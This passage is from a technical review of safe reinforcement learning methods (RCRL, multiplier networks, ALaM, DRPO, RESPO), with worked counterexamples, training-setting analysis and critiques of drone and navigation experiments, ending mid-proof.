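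At an infeasible start, V_h is positive under every policy, so λ(s) would grow forever and the surrogate would have no finite value. Yu and colleagues prevent this with a cap, λ_max. Once λ(s) reaches the cap, the policy minimizes −V + λ_max V_h, which is the same as minimizing V_h − V/λ_max. With a large cap, the return hardly matters and the policy makes V_h as small as it can. Minimizing V_h is also the original problem's objective at infeasible starts, and the algorithm does this without knowing which starts are infeasible.

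Proposition 4.2 in their paper states that if the original and surrogate problems each have a unique optimal solution, the surrogate's optimal policy approaches the original's as λ_max goes to infinity. The proof splits the surrogate into two parts, for starting states inside and outside S_f, and finds the best policy for each part separately. Yu and colleagues justify the split by saying that the policy and the multiplier are set state by state, so the results inside and outside S_f are independent.

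That is true of the multipliers but not of the policy. The return from a start depends on the actions at all later states, and runs from feasible and infeasible starts can pass through the same states. Suppose there are two equally likely starts, P and Q, and a state M where no run starts. A run from Q breaks the rule by 2 immediately and then arrives at M. A run from P can go through M or take a detour that earns 9. At M, a safe action earns 10, and an unsafe action earns 30 but breaks the rule by 1.

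| Route from P | Action at M | Return from P | Return from Q | V_h at P | V_h at Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through M | Safe | 10 | 10 | below 0 | 2 |
| Detour | Safe | 9 | 10 | below 0 | 2 |
| Detour | Unsafe | 9 | 30 | below 0 | 2 |
| Through M | Unsafe | 30 | 30 | 1 | 2 |

The original problem does not include the return from Q, so its only solution is the first row. The surrogate does include it, and for any cap above 21 its only solution is the third row, where the policy takes the detour from P so that it can collect 30 at M when it starts from Q. The unsafe action does not raise the maximum violation from Q, because its violation is 1 and the maximum is already 2. Raising the cap further does not change this solution, so Proposition 4.2 is false as stated.

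Proposition 4.2 can be repaired with an extra assumption. If runs can also start at M, the unsafe action there creates a new violation of 1, so a large enough cap rules out that action. More generally, the proposition holds in a finite environment if the start states cover S_f, as Proposition 4.1 already requires, and the policy can set the action at each state separately. A large enough cap then forces every action inside S_f to be safe. A run that enters S_f from outside has no further violations, so safe actions there never conflict with minimizing V_h at the run's start. The policy that earns the most from each state in S_f under this restriction is also best for runs that arrive from outside.

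A neural-network policy does not meet the last condition, because all states share the same parameters. An update that reduces V_h at an infeasible start can also change the action at a feasible one, and that update may be very large if the infeasible start has a multiplier of 1,000.

### An example with two starts

An example with two equally likely starting states, A and B, shows what the separate multipliers do. Each run consists of one decision, and the choice made in one state does not affect the other.

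| Start | Choice | Return | V_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast | 10 | 0.5 |
| A | Moderate | 8 | −0.1 |
| A | Slow | 2 | −0.5 |
| B | Fast | 10 | 2 |
| B | Slow | 0 | 1 |

A is feasible, and its best safe choice is moderate. B is infeasible because both of its choices have a positive V_h, so the solution to the RCRL problem there is slow, which has the smaller violation. For a given weight λ, the policy picks the choice with the highest return minus λ times V_h. At A, it picks fast if λ is below 3.33, moderate between 3.33 and 15, and slow above 15. At B, it picks fast if λ is below 10 and slow above 10.

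Suppose each update adds 0.1 times V_h to the multiplier. λ(B) starts at zero and rises by 0.2 per update. After 50 updates it reaches 10, and the policy switches to the slow choice. V_h is now 1, which is still positive, so λ(B) keeps rising by 0.1 per update until it reaches the cap, without affecting the choice at B. With a cap below 10, the policy would never leave the fast choice, and a designer does not know this threshold in advance.

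Now suppose that A and B share one multiplier, which responds to the average of their V_h values.

| Shared λ | Choice at A | Choice at B | Average V_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.33 | Fast | Fast | 1.25 |
| 3.33 to 10 | Moderate | Fast | 0.95 |
| 10 to 15 | Moderate | Slow | 0.45 |
| Above 15 | Slow | Slow | 0.25 |

The average is positive in every row, so λ never stops rising. While λ is between 10 and 15, the policy makes the right choice at both starts. After about 210 updates, λ passes 15 and the policy switches to slow at A, where the return falls from 8 to 2. This drop is unnecessary, because A was already safe and going slow there doesn't make B any safer. A designer could prevent it by tolerating an average V_h of exactly 0.45, but would have to know beforehand how much violation is unavoidable at B.

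With its own multiplier, A is unaffected by B, but the policy there never settles on one action. While λ(A) is below 3.33, the policy picks fast and each update raises λ(A) by 0.05. Once λ(A) is above 3.33, the policy picks moderate and each update lowers it by only 0.01. Five safe updates therefore cancel the increase from one violation, λ(A) drops below 3.33 again, and the cycle repeats. The policy breaks the rule after one update in six. A smaller step size narrows the range over which λ(A) moves but leaves this proportion unchanged.

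Over the cycle, V_h averages exactly zero and the return averages 8.33, more than any safe choice can earn. The multiplier has enforced the constraint only on average over time, which the method was meant to avoid. Stopping at a random point in the cycle gives a one-in-six chance of an unsafe policy.

The surrogate problem has the correct solution. If one compares each choice at its worst possible multiplier, as Proposition 4.2 does, moderate wins at A and slow wins at B for any cap above 10. The cycle arises because the alternating updates look for a *saddle point*, a policy and a set of multipliers that are each the best response to the other, and A has none. The best multiplier for the moderate choice is zero, since V_h is negative, but at zero the policy prefers fast. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) describes the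 Lagrangian as a game between two players and warns that optimizing it may fail when the problem is not convex. Ma and colleagues' interpretation of the multipliers assumes that a saddle point exists, so it does not hold at A. The best safe choice there satisfies the constraint with room to spare, yet λ(A) stays near 3.33 instead of falling to zero.

An additional penalty can end the cycle. Zhang and colleagues add a quadratic term with strength ρ. When the multiplier is zero, this term equals ρ/2 times the square of V_h for a violation and zero for a safe choice. At A, it penalizes the fast choice by ρ/8. If ρ is above 16, this outweighs the 2 units of additional return, so the policy picks moderate and the multiplier can stay at zero. They cite the general result from classical optimization theory that a finite penalty is enough. But the threshold depends on the problem, and a very large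 penalty can produce gradients that disrupt training, so they also cap ρ.

### What changes with continuous actions

The cycle at A arises because the policy must jump from a V_h of 0.5 to one of −0.1, with nothing in between. Most robots and cars have continuous controls, such as a brake that the policy can press by any amount. Suppose that the policy at A can set V_h to any value v between −0.5 and 0.5, and that its return is

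$$R(v) = 8 + 4v - 4v^2$$

Without a penalty, the best choice is v = 0.5, with a return of 9. For a weight λ, the policy maximizes R(v) − λv, and setting the derivative to zero gives v = (4 − λ)/8, so a small change in λ now produces a small change in behavior. At λ = 4, V_h is exactly zero and the return is 8. The multiplier stops changing there because there is no violation or spare margin, and the updates have reached a saddle point. With the same step size of 0.1, each update closes 1/80 of the distance to λ = 4, so the distance halves about every 55 updates.

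But if λ starts at zero, it approaches 4 from below, and the violation V_h shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. A small safety margin fixes this. If the constraint is V_h ≤ −0.01, λ settles at 4.08 and the policy becomes safe after a finite number of updates, though the margin lowers the return by about 0.04. A margin also helps because discounting tends to make the learned safety value understate the true V_h.

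The cycle can occur even with continuous actions. In the example, the curve R(v) bends downwards everywhere, so each weight has a single best response, which changes smoothly with the weight. If the curve sagged in the middle, the policy would jump across the sag at some value of λ, and the cycle could return. Driving problems often have curves like this. A car heading for an obstacle in the middle of the road can safely steer left or right, but the average of those two actions hits the obstacle.

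Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases in their convergence proof. They assume that the set of possible actions is convex, so any mixture of two allowed actions is also allowed. They also assume that the return is a concave function of the policy and that the safety value at every state is a convex function of it. Steering around an obstacle violates the safety assumption. They say that researchers usually obtain convexity by describing a policy by how often it visits each state, but that this approach is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

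### Multipliers that affect their neighbours

In the two-start example, A and B had separate multipliers. A network cannot separate them as fully if the two states look similar. Suppose that the cap is 100 and that the network, in fitting a value of 100 at B, also raises λ(A) to 20. Because this is above 15, the policy switches to slow at A and loses the same 6 units of return as with a shared multiplier. The negative V_h at A pushes λ(A) back down, but the positive V_h at B keeps pushing the shared parameters the other way. With a cap of 50 and the same proportional error, λ(A) would be 10 and the choice at A would still be right. Such errors are a reason to keep the cap low, even though Proposition 4.2 requires it to go to infinity.

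Zhang and colleagues attribute the unstable training of multiplier networks to two effects. The first is this spread of high penalties to safe states near a hazard. The second is forgetting. As the policy improves, it visits hazardous states less often, and the network may lose the penalties it had correctly learned there. Ma and colleagues had acknowledged that their method oscillates, and they reduced the oscillation by waiting to train the network until the cost value was close to its limit.

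Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change how the network learns. An ordinary gradient step moves the network's parameters, and the resulting change in λ(s) can differ greatly from the change that the violation at s warrants. Their method instead computes a target for each sampled state, equal to the old multiplier plus ρ times the violation, or zero if that sum is negative. It then fits the network to these targets by supervised learning. Training oscillated more when they restored the gradient step and kept the quadratic penalty.

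In one of their navigation tasks, they mapped the multipliers around obstacles at different speeds. Their network gave high values to the obstacles and to a zone around them that widened as speed and braking distance increased. A network trained by Ma and colleagues' method gave high values almost everywhere at high speed, so it no longer separated safe positions from dangerous ones. Both networks enforced a limit on the cost value function, but RCRL trains its multipliers with the same kind of gradient step and could have the same problem.

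## The RCRL training algorithm and its tests

RCRL trains four neural networks at once: a critic for reward, a critic for safety, an actor, and a network that outputs the multiplier λ(s). Yu and colleagues wrote two versions of the algorithm and tested them on three kinds of simulated tasks, but the correct feasible set is known for only one kind.

### One training step

At each step the system takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The program records the reward r and the constraint value h(s), then updates the networks in turn.

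The reward critic Q(s, a) moves towards the usual temporal-difference target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The safety critic Q_h(s, a) estimates the largest h on the trajectory that starts with action a and follows the policy afterwards. Its target is the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues, applied to the current policy:

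$$y_h = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{\, h(s),\; Q_h(s', \pi(s')) \,\}$$

Both critics reduce the squared gap between their estimate and the target. The actor then changes its parameters θ so as to lower −Q + λ(s)Q_h, the surrogate Lagrangian at a single state. The gradient is

$$\nabla_a\big[-Q(s,a) + \lambda(s)\,Q_h(s,a)\big]\Big|_{a=\pi(s)} \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s)$$

The first factor measures how the loss changes with the action, and the second how the action changes with the parameters. Finally, the multiplier network moves its parameters ξ in the direction that raises the same expression:

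$$Q_h(s, \pi(s))\, \nabla_\xi \lambda_\xi(s)$$

If the safety critic predicts a violation at s, this step raises λ(s). If it predicts a safe trajectory, the step lowers λ(s).

Suppose a drone must stay below a height of 1.5 and is at 1.4, still rising, so h is −0.1. The safety critic's value for the next state is 0.3, a prediction that the drone will overshoot the limit by 0.3. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.01 × (−0.1) + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.296. If the estimate for the present state is 0.2, the update raises it.

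Suppose that one more unit of thrust would raise Q by 0.4 and Q_h by 0.1. With λ(s) = 3, the loss changes by −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the actor adds thrust. With λ(s) = 5, the loss changes by +0.1, so the actor reduces thrust. The predicted violation keeps increasing λ(s), so a multiplier that starts at 3 eventually passes 4, and the actor then starts to reduce thrust.

A large multiplier has no effect on the policy where the safety critic is flat. For example, a drone hovering above its height limit has the same safety value whether it stays or descends, so the slope of Q_h towards descent is zero, and remains zero when multiplied by λ(s). Only the reward then affects whether the drone descends, even though λ(s) keeps rising because Q_h is positive. This zero slope illustrates the objection that RCRL cannot ensure a return to the feasible set.

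### The off-policy version

Yu and colleagues call their first version Reachable Actor Critic (RAC). It is *off-policy*, meaning it learns from a stored record of past steps, including steps that earlier policies took. The record holds 50,000 steps, and each update draws 512 of them. RAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm whose policy picks actions partly at random to explore. In tests, the policy takes its average action.

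The last layer of the multiplier network is a *softplus* function, ln(1 + eˣ), which keeps every multiplier positive. A new network usually produces raw outputs near zero, so the multipliers start at about ln 2, or 0.69. Softplus has no upper limit, so the cap λ_max must come from elsewhere. Proposition 4.2 depends on this cap, but the published table of settings gives no value for it.

The three kinds of network learn at very different speeds. In the table, speed means the learning rate divided by the number of steps between updates, relative to the same ratio for the multiplier network.

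| Network | Learning rate, start to end | Steps between updates | Speed at the start | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2,000 | 120 |
| Actor | 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 100 | 30 |
| Multiplier | 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ | 12 | 1 | 1 |

These ratios roughly indicate how fast the weights move, because RAC's optimizer, Adam, limits the change in each weight per update to roughly the learning rate. The order agrees with the convergence proof, in which the critics are fastest and the multipliers slowest. But the proof requires the gaps between the learning rates to widen without limit during training, and here they narrow.

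### The on-policy version

For tasks with sensor input, Yu and colleagues wrote a second version, Reachability Constrained Optimization (RCO). It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an *on-policy* algorithm that collects a batch of fresh steps, learns from them and discards them. Each batch has 8,000 steps, and each run lasts at most 1,000 steps.

RCO fits the safety value function to a simpler target, the largest h between each recorded step and the end of the run. According to the pseudocode, this target has no discount, so it avoids the bias that makes distant crashes look safe. But it leaves out anything that would have happened after the run ended.

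The actor's update uses two *advantages*, one for reward and one for safety, and λ(s) weights the safety advantage. An advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. As in ordinary PPO, the actor gains nothing further from changing an action's probability by more than 20%. The multiplier's learning rate starts at 10⁻⁴, a third of the actor's, and both rates fall to zero.

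The pseudocode also updates the multipliers from the safety advantage, which cannot work if taken literally. An advantage averages zero over the current policy's actions in every state, whether the state is safe or bound to lead to a violation. At best, its average after the actor's update shows whether the new policy is safer than the old one. To enforce V_h ≤ 0, the update must use V_h itself, as in RAC.

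### A test with a known answer

The first experiment used a *double integrator*, a system in which the controller sets the acceleration of a point moving along a line. The acceleration had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the position and velocity between −5 and 5.

This is the braking car with a wall at each end. From speed v, the point needs v²/(2 × 0.5) = v² units to stop, so a point at position x moving right is feasible exactly when x + v² is at most 5. At the centre, the highest feasible speed is 2.24. Applying the same formula in both directions gives the largest feasible set an area of 42, while the safe set is a square with an area of 100. A method that treated every safe state as feasible would therefore be wrong about more than half of the square.

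Yu and colleagues computed the true boundary with a numerical Hamilton-Jacobi solver and plotted it against the learned one. They describe the match as exact. They also plotted the feasible sets of two controllers that plan ahead with a known model of the system. The controller that had to end each plan in a safe region had a correct feasible set, apart from some discretization error. The one that had to satisfy a barrier condition had a smaller set.

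Discounting should push the learned boundary outwards, so this error must have been too small to notice in the plot. The paper gives no numerical measure of the mismatch. The test is good evidence that the safety critic can learn the right set while the policy is still changing, but the problem has only two dimensions, and a grid would have worked as well.

### A drone between two heights

In the second experiment, a simulated drone flew in a vertical plane and had to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5. The state had 12 numbers, six for the drone's own motion and six for the next point on the circle. The circle had a radius of 1 and its centre at height 1, so two thirds of it lay outside the permitted band. The best safe path follows the circle inside the band and runs along the height limits for the rest of the lap.

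Training runs began at random positions, speeds and angles. The starting heights ranged from 0.25 to 1.75, so a third of the runs broke the rule at the first step. Yu and colleagues trained RAC and four alternatives, all built on SAC, five times each:

- SAC-Lagrangian limits the expected cost and has a single multiplier.
- SAC-Reward Shaping subtracts 0.5 times h from the reward.
- SAC-CBF replaces V_h with the barrier condition, with μ = 0.1.
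- SAC-SI replaces V_h with a safety index.

RAC learned to fly without violations and followed the circle closely wherever the band allowed it. SAC-CBF also avoided violations, but flew level. Under the reward's weights, a drone that flies level at height 1 loses an average of 5 points per step to height error, while one that follows the best path inside the band loses about 0.9. SAC-SI flew above the upper limit and also moved horizontally. The other two methods earned more reward than RAC by violating the constraint to an extent that the paper calls unacceptable.

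One of those two, reward shaping, had little chance of holding the drone at 1.5 because its penalty was too small. At the top of the circle, rising from 1.5 to 1.6 improves the tracking reward by 0.9 per step but increases the penalty by only 0.05. When the drone is directly below the top, the best height under this reward is about 1.98, almost at the top itself. Holding the drone at 1.5 would take a penalty coefficient of about 10, twenty times the value in the experiment. The table of settings does not list the cost budget for SAC-Lagrangian, so it is unclear how strict a limit its policy had to meet. As with the barrier condition, the test is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned alternative would do.

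The safety result also comes from only four starting states, all with the drone at rest. Two were level with the centre of the circle, one on each side, and the other two were at heights of 0.53 and 1.47. All four are feasible because the drone can hover. But RCRL is meant to ensure safety from every state in the largest feasible set, and the boundary of that set depends on speed. The hard cases are states where the drone is still inside the band but must brake at once, such as when it is climbing fast at a height of 1.3.

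A lap takes the drone past both limits while it is moving, so the four flights tested more than hovering. But the policy set the drone's speed on the way to the limits, so the flights didn't test whether it could recover from a speed it hadn't set. The paper also plots the learned feasible set at vertical speeds of −1, 0 and 1. The plots look right, because the set is narrower than the band when the drone is moving. Checking them would require starting flights just inside and just outside the learned boundary and counting the violations, but the paper reports no such flights.

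### Robots that see through lidar

The third experiment used Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks for simulated robots. A point, a car or a four-legged robot had to reach a goal while avoiding either marked hazard zones or solid pillars. The robots were not given the locations of the zones or pillars and had to rely on sensors such as lidar, which measures distances to nearby objects. The point and car tasks each had 76 sensor values, while the four-legged robot's task had 112 sensor values and 12 motor controls.

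Yu and colleagues compared RCO with plain PPO and with three constrained versions of PPO, one using a cost budget, one a barrier condition and one a safety index. RCO had the lowest violation rate and a comparable or better return. The violation rates of the barrier and safety-index versions kept fluctuating just above zero. Yu and colleagues report the results as training curves, without a table of final numbers.

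Nobody knows the true feasible set in these tasks, and with lidar it is unclear what the set would contain. The theory defines V_h on complete states, but two states can produce the same sensor readings, for example if one obstacle hides another, and one may be feasible while the other is not. The safety critic receives only the readings, so it gives both states the same value. Since it minimizes squared error, that value is the average of the true ones. If the true values are −0.4 and +0.2 and equally common, the critic learns −0.1 and classifies the readings as safe, although half of the runs from there end in a violation. This probably seldom mattered in Safety Gym, since violation rates were low, but those rates come from ordinary runs, not from a search for such cases.

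### What happened when others ran it

Li and colleagues re-ran RAC as a baseline for their own method, which partly made up for the earlier test's use of only four hovering starts. They had each method classify many starting states as safe or unsafe, then ran its policy from each one to see what happened. Their three control tasks were a drone on a circular path within a height band, a drone in three dimensions, and an F-16 that had to hold a low altitude. The RESPO paper also re-tested RCRL.

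In every task, RAC accepted fewer unsafe starts than the method that limited expected cost, which accepted the most. On the F-16, RAC stabilized the aircraft nearly as often as the testers' own method but accepted more unsafe starts.

They also trained RAC five times on each of two tasks in which a simulated robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. With HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the policies averaged 391.7 violations per episode, with a standard deviation of 536.3. Two of the five policies broke the limit at almost every step. The average and standard deviation fit three runs with almost no violations and two with about 980 each. If the rewards split the same way, the safe policies earned about 2,250 and the unsafe ones about 9,150.

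A policy behaves like this when the penalty has nearly disappeared. The speed limit is easy to obey, and three runs learned to obey it, so the other two failed because of the training rather than the constrained problem. Five drone runs had no such failure, but they could not rule out similar problems on other tasks.

### Violations during training

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL violates the constraint more often early in training than more conservative methods do. They explain that it explores the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside, and say their concern is safety after training. The multipliers probably contribute too, because they start at about 0.69 everywhere and grow slowly. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but each one could be a collision on a real robot.

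Within months, several of the same researchers addressed the problem in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022). The paper presented Distributional Reachability Policy Optimization (DRPO), which learns a model of the environment by training five networks on real steps to predict the next state. DRPO uses these networks to simulate runs of ten steps, and the critics and the policy learn from data that is 90% simulated.

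A learned model makes mistakes, especially early on, so DRPO treats the safety value as uncertain. Its safety critic returns an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the constraint applies to a pessimistic estimate:

$$Z_\beta(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + k_\beta\, \sigma(s,a)$$

With k_β = 2, the true value is below the estimate in 97.7% of cases if the critic's normal distribution is accurate. An action with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation σ of 0.1 has an estimate of −0.1 and passes. If σ is 0.2, the estimate is +0.1 and the action fails. As the model improves, σ shrinks and the policy can use more of the feasible set.

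DRPO also trains a second policy, the *shield*, which ignores reward and only minimizes this estimate. During training, if even the shield could not be expected to keep the system safe after the main policy's action, the shield acts instead. In tests, the program looks for a mixture of the two actions that passes this check, trying ten equal steps between them. DRPO gives up RCRL's single policy and returns to a back-up controller, which Yu and colleagues had set out to avoid. The constraint also changes, requiring only that the shield could keep the system safe after the action, so the main policy may be unsafe without the shield.

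Yu, Zou and colleagues compared DRPO with seven other algorithms, including RAC, on a cart that balances a pole, the drone task and two Safety Gym tasks. DRPO had the fewest total violations during training on all four tasks, and on all but the cart task it was also the first to reach a violation-free policy. Its return was sometimes slightly lower. A version without the shield and the pessimistic estimate already did well, so much of the improvement comes from training in a model. Adding either part reduced violations further, and adding both worked best.

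The comparison is less informative about RAC. Training on the drone lasted only 100 episodes, or at most 36,000 steps. At RAC's original settings, no weight in the multiplier network could have moved by more than about 0.002 in that time. The new experiment therefore used a learning rate that started 500 times higher and updated the multipliers twice per step instead of once every 12 steps. These changes made the multipliers learn 12,000 times as fast as before and, at the start of training, slightly faster than the actor. The convergence proof requires them to learn more slowly than the actor.

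Without its shield, DRPO trained policies that still broke the rule at times, which Yu, Zou and colleagues attribute to the cap on the multipliers. If the predicted violation is tiny, even the largest permitted multiplier produces a small penalty. With a cap of 100 and a predicted violation of 0.001, for instance, the penalty is 0.1, which a slightly larger gain in reward outweighs. The shield fixes this because it responds only to the sign of the estimate.

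### Fitting the multiplier function directly

DRPO kept RCRL's multiplier network and its gradient step. Zhang and colleagues replaced that step because it is not true *dual ascent*, the Lagrange method's own update, which turns λ(s) into λ(s) + αF(s) for a violation F at s. A gradient step on the network's weights w instead changes the multiplier by approximately

$$\Delta\lambda(s) \approx \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,F(x)\; \nabla_w \lambda(x) \cdot \nabla_w \lambda(s)\,\big]$$

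The multiplier at s thus changes in response to violations at every sampled state x, to the extent that the same weights affect the multipliers at both states. The size of the step is also wrong. For a softplus output with a single weight, the change is αF multiplied by (1 − e^(−λ))². This factor is 0.9 at λ = 3 but 0.0001 at λ = 0.01, so a multiplier close to zero barely changes in response to a violation. Adam rescales the change in the weight, but at λ = 0.01 the multiplier still changes a hundred times too slowly. RAC's two failed HalfCheetah runs may be an example of this.

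The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM) takes five regression steps towards its target, max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0}, after every 200 policy updates. The target comes from the quadratic penalty. Under the convexity assumptions of the ALaM proof, a policy that is the best response to a multiplier λ plus a penalty of strength ρ is also the best response to a multiplier of λ + ρF alone, so the network learns that value. The penalty also affects the policy before the network has learned anything. With λ = 3, ρ = 5 and a violation of 0.5, the constraint immediately has a weight of 5.5 in the policy update. The program raises ρ by 1% whenever the typical violation exceeds 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

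Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five runs of four million steps per task. They compared it with seven other methods, including a plain multiplier network, a single multiplier and the controller by Stooke and colleagues. Averaged over the tasks, ALaM had the best combination of high return and low cost, and it oscillated much less than the plain network. They report these results in curves and a summary plot, without a table of scores. All of the experiments constrained the discounted cost value function, with a limit of 0.1, and none constrained V_h. This could matter because the cost value is never negative, so a safe state is at most 0.1 below the limit. At ρ = 5, its multiplier's target therefore falls by at most 0.5 per update. V_h has no such lower bound, so a state with a safety margin of 2 would have its target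 lowered by 10 in one update, and the network could generalize part of that drop to nearby dangerous states.

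## The RESPO method, which estimates the chance of a future violation

RCRL assumes that the start state and the policy together determine everything that follows. This assumption fails if, for example, a gust of wind disturbs the system or the policy chooses its actions partly at random. Ganai and colleagues designed RESPO for such cases. RESPO estimates the probability that the policy will later violate the constraint from each state, and uses this probability to set how much reward and violations count in training at that state. It also measures harm by the discounted total V_c instead of the largest violation V_h, and uses a single multiplier λ for all states.

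### Objections to RCRL

When outcomes are random, V_h has to be an average over possible runs, and this average can be in the safe range despite a small chance of a violation. Suppose a drone has a 1% chance of crashing, in which case its largest h is 1, and otherwise its largest h is −0.5. The average is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−0.5) = −0.485, so a critic that learned it would classify the state as safe.

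The recursion for V_h does not produce the right average of the largest h in a run. Suppose h is 1 now, 0 at the next step, and then either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The largest h is 1 in half of the runs and 2 in the other half, so its average is 1.5. But the recursion returns 1, because the current h is 1 and the value of the next state is also 1, the average of 0 and 2.

Requiring guaranteed safety would be too strict. With enough noise, most states carry some risk under every policy, so the feasible set shrinks to almost nothing. Ganai and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test of feasibility with the probability of a future violation.

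They also object that V_h gives a weak training signal, because it changes only when the largest violation changes. The next table compares V_h at the start of a run with the plain sum of the violations.

| Violations, step by step | V_h | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 4, 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 once | 9 | 9 |
| 1 at each of ten steps | 1 | 10 |

The runs 5, 5, 5 and 5, 0, 0 have the same V_h at the first step, although the second run recovers at once. RCRL still gets some signal because it also trains on later states, and at the second step V_h is 5 in the first run and 0 in the second. It gets no such signal when the worst violation comes last. In the runs 4, 4, 5 and 0, 0, 5, V_h is 5 at every step, so the policy gets no credit for avoiding the two early violations.

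For the same reason, a policy trained with RCRL might not return to the feasible set after leaving it, like the drone that hovers above its height limit.

Ganai and colleagues demonstrated this with the double integrator, the point on a line from RCRL's first experiment. They started the point within the limits but moving too fast to stop in time. RESPO's policy brought it back to the feasible set and RCRL's did not. However, they had set h to 1 anywhere outside the limits and 0 inside, so a small overshoot has the same V_h as a large one, and minimizing V_h gives no incentive even to brake. An h based on distance would have given an incentive to brake, but not to return once the point had stopped outside the limits.

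### When the sum is the worse measure

The last two rows of the table show the opposite problem. Minimizing the sum favours one violation of 9 over ten violations of 1, even with a discount of 0.99, because the ten small violations still add up to 9.56. Minimizing V_h favours the ten small ones. If h measures how hard a robot arm presses on a person, one push of 9 may break a bone while ten light touches do no harm. If h measures a radiation dose above a limit, the sum is closer to the actual damage.

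A designer who uses the sum can correct for this by changing the scale of h. Squaring h makes the comparison 81 against 10, so the ten small violations now have the lower sum. V_h doesn't need such adjustments, because it ranks runs by their worst moment, and any rescaling that keeps larger violations larger preserves that ranking. With RESPO, the scale of h affects how the policy behaves wherever violations are unavoidable.

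Neither measure has an advantage when runs start from feasible states in a deterministic environment. If a run has no violations, its largest violation and the sum of its violations are both zero.

### The reachability estimation function

The *reachability estimation function* (REF) of a policy, written φ^π, is the probability that the policy breaks the constraint at some time after starting from a given state, with the starting moment included:

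$$\phi^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\max_{t\ge 0}\; \mathbb{1}_{h(s_t)>0}\Big], \qquad s_0 = s$$

The indicator is 1 at a step that violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Its maximum over a run is 1 if any step violates the constraint, so the average of this maximum over runs is the probability that a run contains a violation.

Unlike the average of V_h, this quantity has an exact recursion:

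$$\phi^{\pi}(s) = \max\big\{\,\mathbb{1}_{h(s)>0},\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\phi^{\pi}(s')]\,\big\}$$

If s breaks the rule, both sides are 1, because the violation has already happened and no probability exceeds 1. If s satisfies the rule, a violation occurs in the run exactly when one occurs from the next state onwards, and the probability of that is the average of φ^π(s′) over the possible next states. The recursion works because the indicator is always either 1, which is the largest value the maximum can take, or 0, which never affects the maximum. The problem in the earlier example, where an h of 1 might or might not be the largest on the run, therefore cannot arise.

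RESPO trains a network p(s) to approximate the REF. After each step from s to s′, the target for p(s) is

$$\max\{\,\mathbb{1}_{h(s)>0},\; \gamma\, p(s')\,\}$$

The discount γ makes the update a contraction, but it also changes what p measures. p becomes the average of γ^k over runs, where k is the number of steps until the first violation and runs without a violation count as zero. At γ = 0.99, a state with a certain first violation 100 steps ahead has a p of 0.37, the same as a state with a 37% chance of a violation at the next step and no risk after that. If the certain violation is 500 steps ahead, p is 0.007, so the network's output hardly differs from its output for a safe state.

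*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a method that estimates the probability of reaching a target safely. Discounting makes that method underestimate the chance of success, which is a cautious error, but it makes RESPO underestimate the chance of a future violation. Pan and colleagues correct for the discount with a compensation factor, the average of γ^T over successful runs that take T steps, while RESPO has no such correction.

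But over unlimited time, the undiscounted probability cannot distinguish a small constant risk from an imminent crash. If a drone has a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step, it will eventually break the rule, so its exact REF is 1, the same as for a drone about to crash. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the probability is 63%. The discounted p at γ = 0.99 is only about 0.09, so it does distinguish the two drones.

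### The objective

RESPO uses the REF of the safest policy, φ*, to divide the training objective between reward and harm:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[V^{\pi}(s)\,(1-\phi^*(s)) - V_c^{\pi}(s)\,\phi^*(s)\big]$$

subject to V_c^π(s) = 0 with probability 1 − φ*(s) at every start state.

In a deterministic environment, φ* is 0 at a feasible initial state and 1 at an infeasible one. From a feasible state, the policy must then maximize its return without any violation, and from an infeasible state it must minimize the discounted sum of its violations. This is RCRL's problem with V_c in place of V_h.

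The constraint is harder to interpret when φ* lies between 0 and 1. V_c^π(s) is an average, so it has a single value and cannot be zero with some probability. Read strictly, the constraint cannot be satisfied from such a state, because even the policy with the lowest cost sometimes leads to a violation. In the training objective, this probability becomes a weight of 1 − φ*(s) on the penalty term.

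In stochastic environments, φ* also depends on how "safest" is defined. The RESPO paper takes φ* from a policy that minimizes V_c, while Ganai and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, define it as the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve. Suppose one action always leads to a violation with a cost of 1, and another has a 10% chance of leading to a violation with a cost of 50. The first has the lower expected cost (1 against 5), so φ* is 1 by the paper's definition and reward has no weight. By the survey's definition, φ* is 0.1 and reward has a weight of 0.9. The two definitions agree in deterministic environments, where a policy either can avoid every violation or cannot.

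Knowing φ* would solve a problem with RCRL's surrogate. In the earlier example with starts P and Q, the surrogate counted the return from the infeasible start Q, so its best policy broke the rule at the shared state M and sent runs from P on a detour. RESPO's objective gives the return from Q no weight. Breaking the rule at M also raises Q's total violation from 2 to 3, although it left V_h unchanged. The safe action at M is therefore best for both starts, and runs from P no longer need the detour.

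### When a zero cost means lasting safety

RESPO can constrain V_c in place of V_h because its h is never negative. Proposition 1 in the paper states that V_c^π(s) is zero if and only if the policy never breaks the rule from s. The proof takes one step in each direction:

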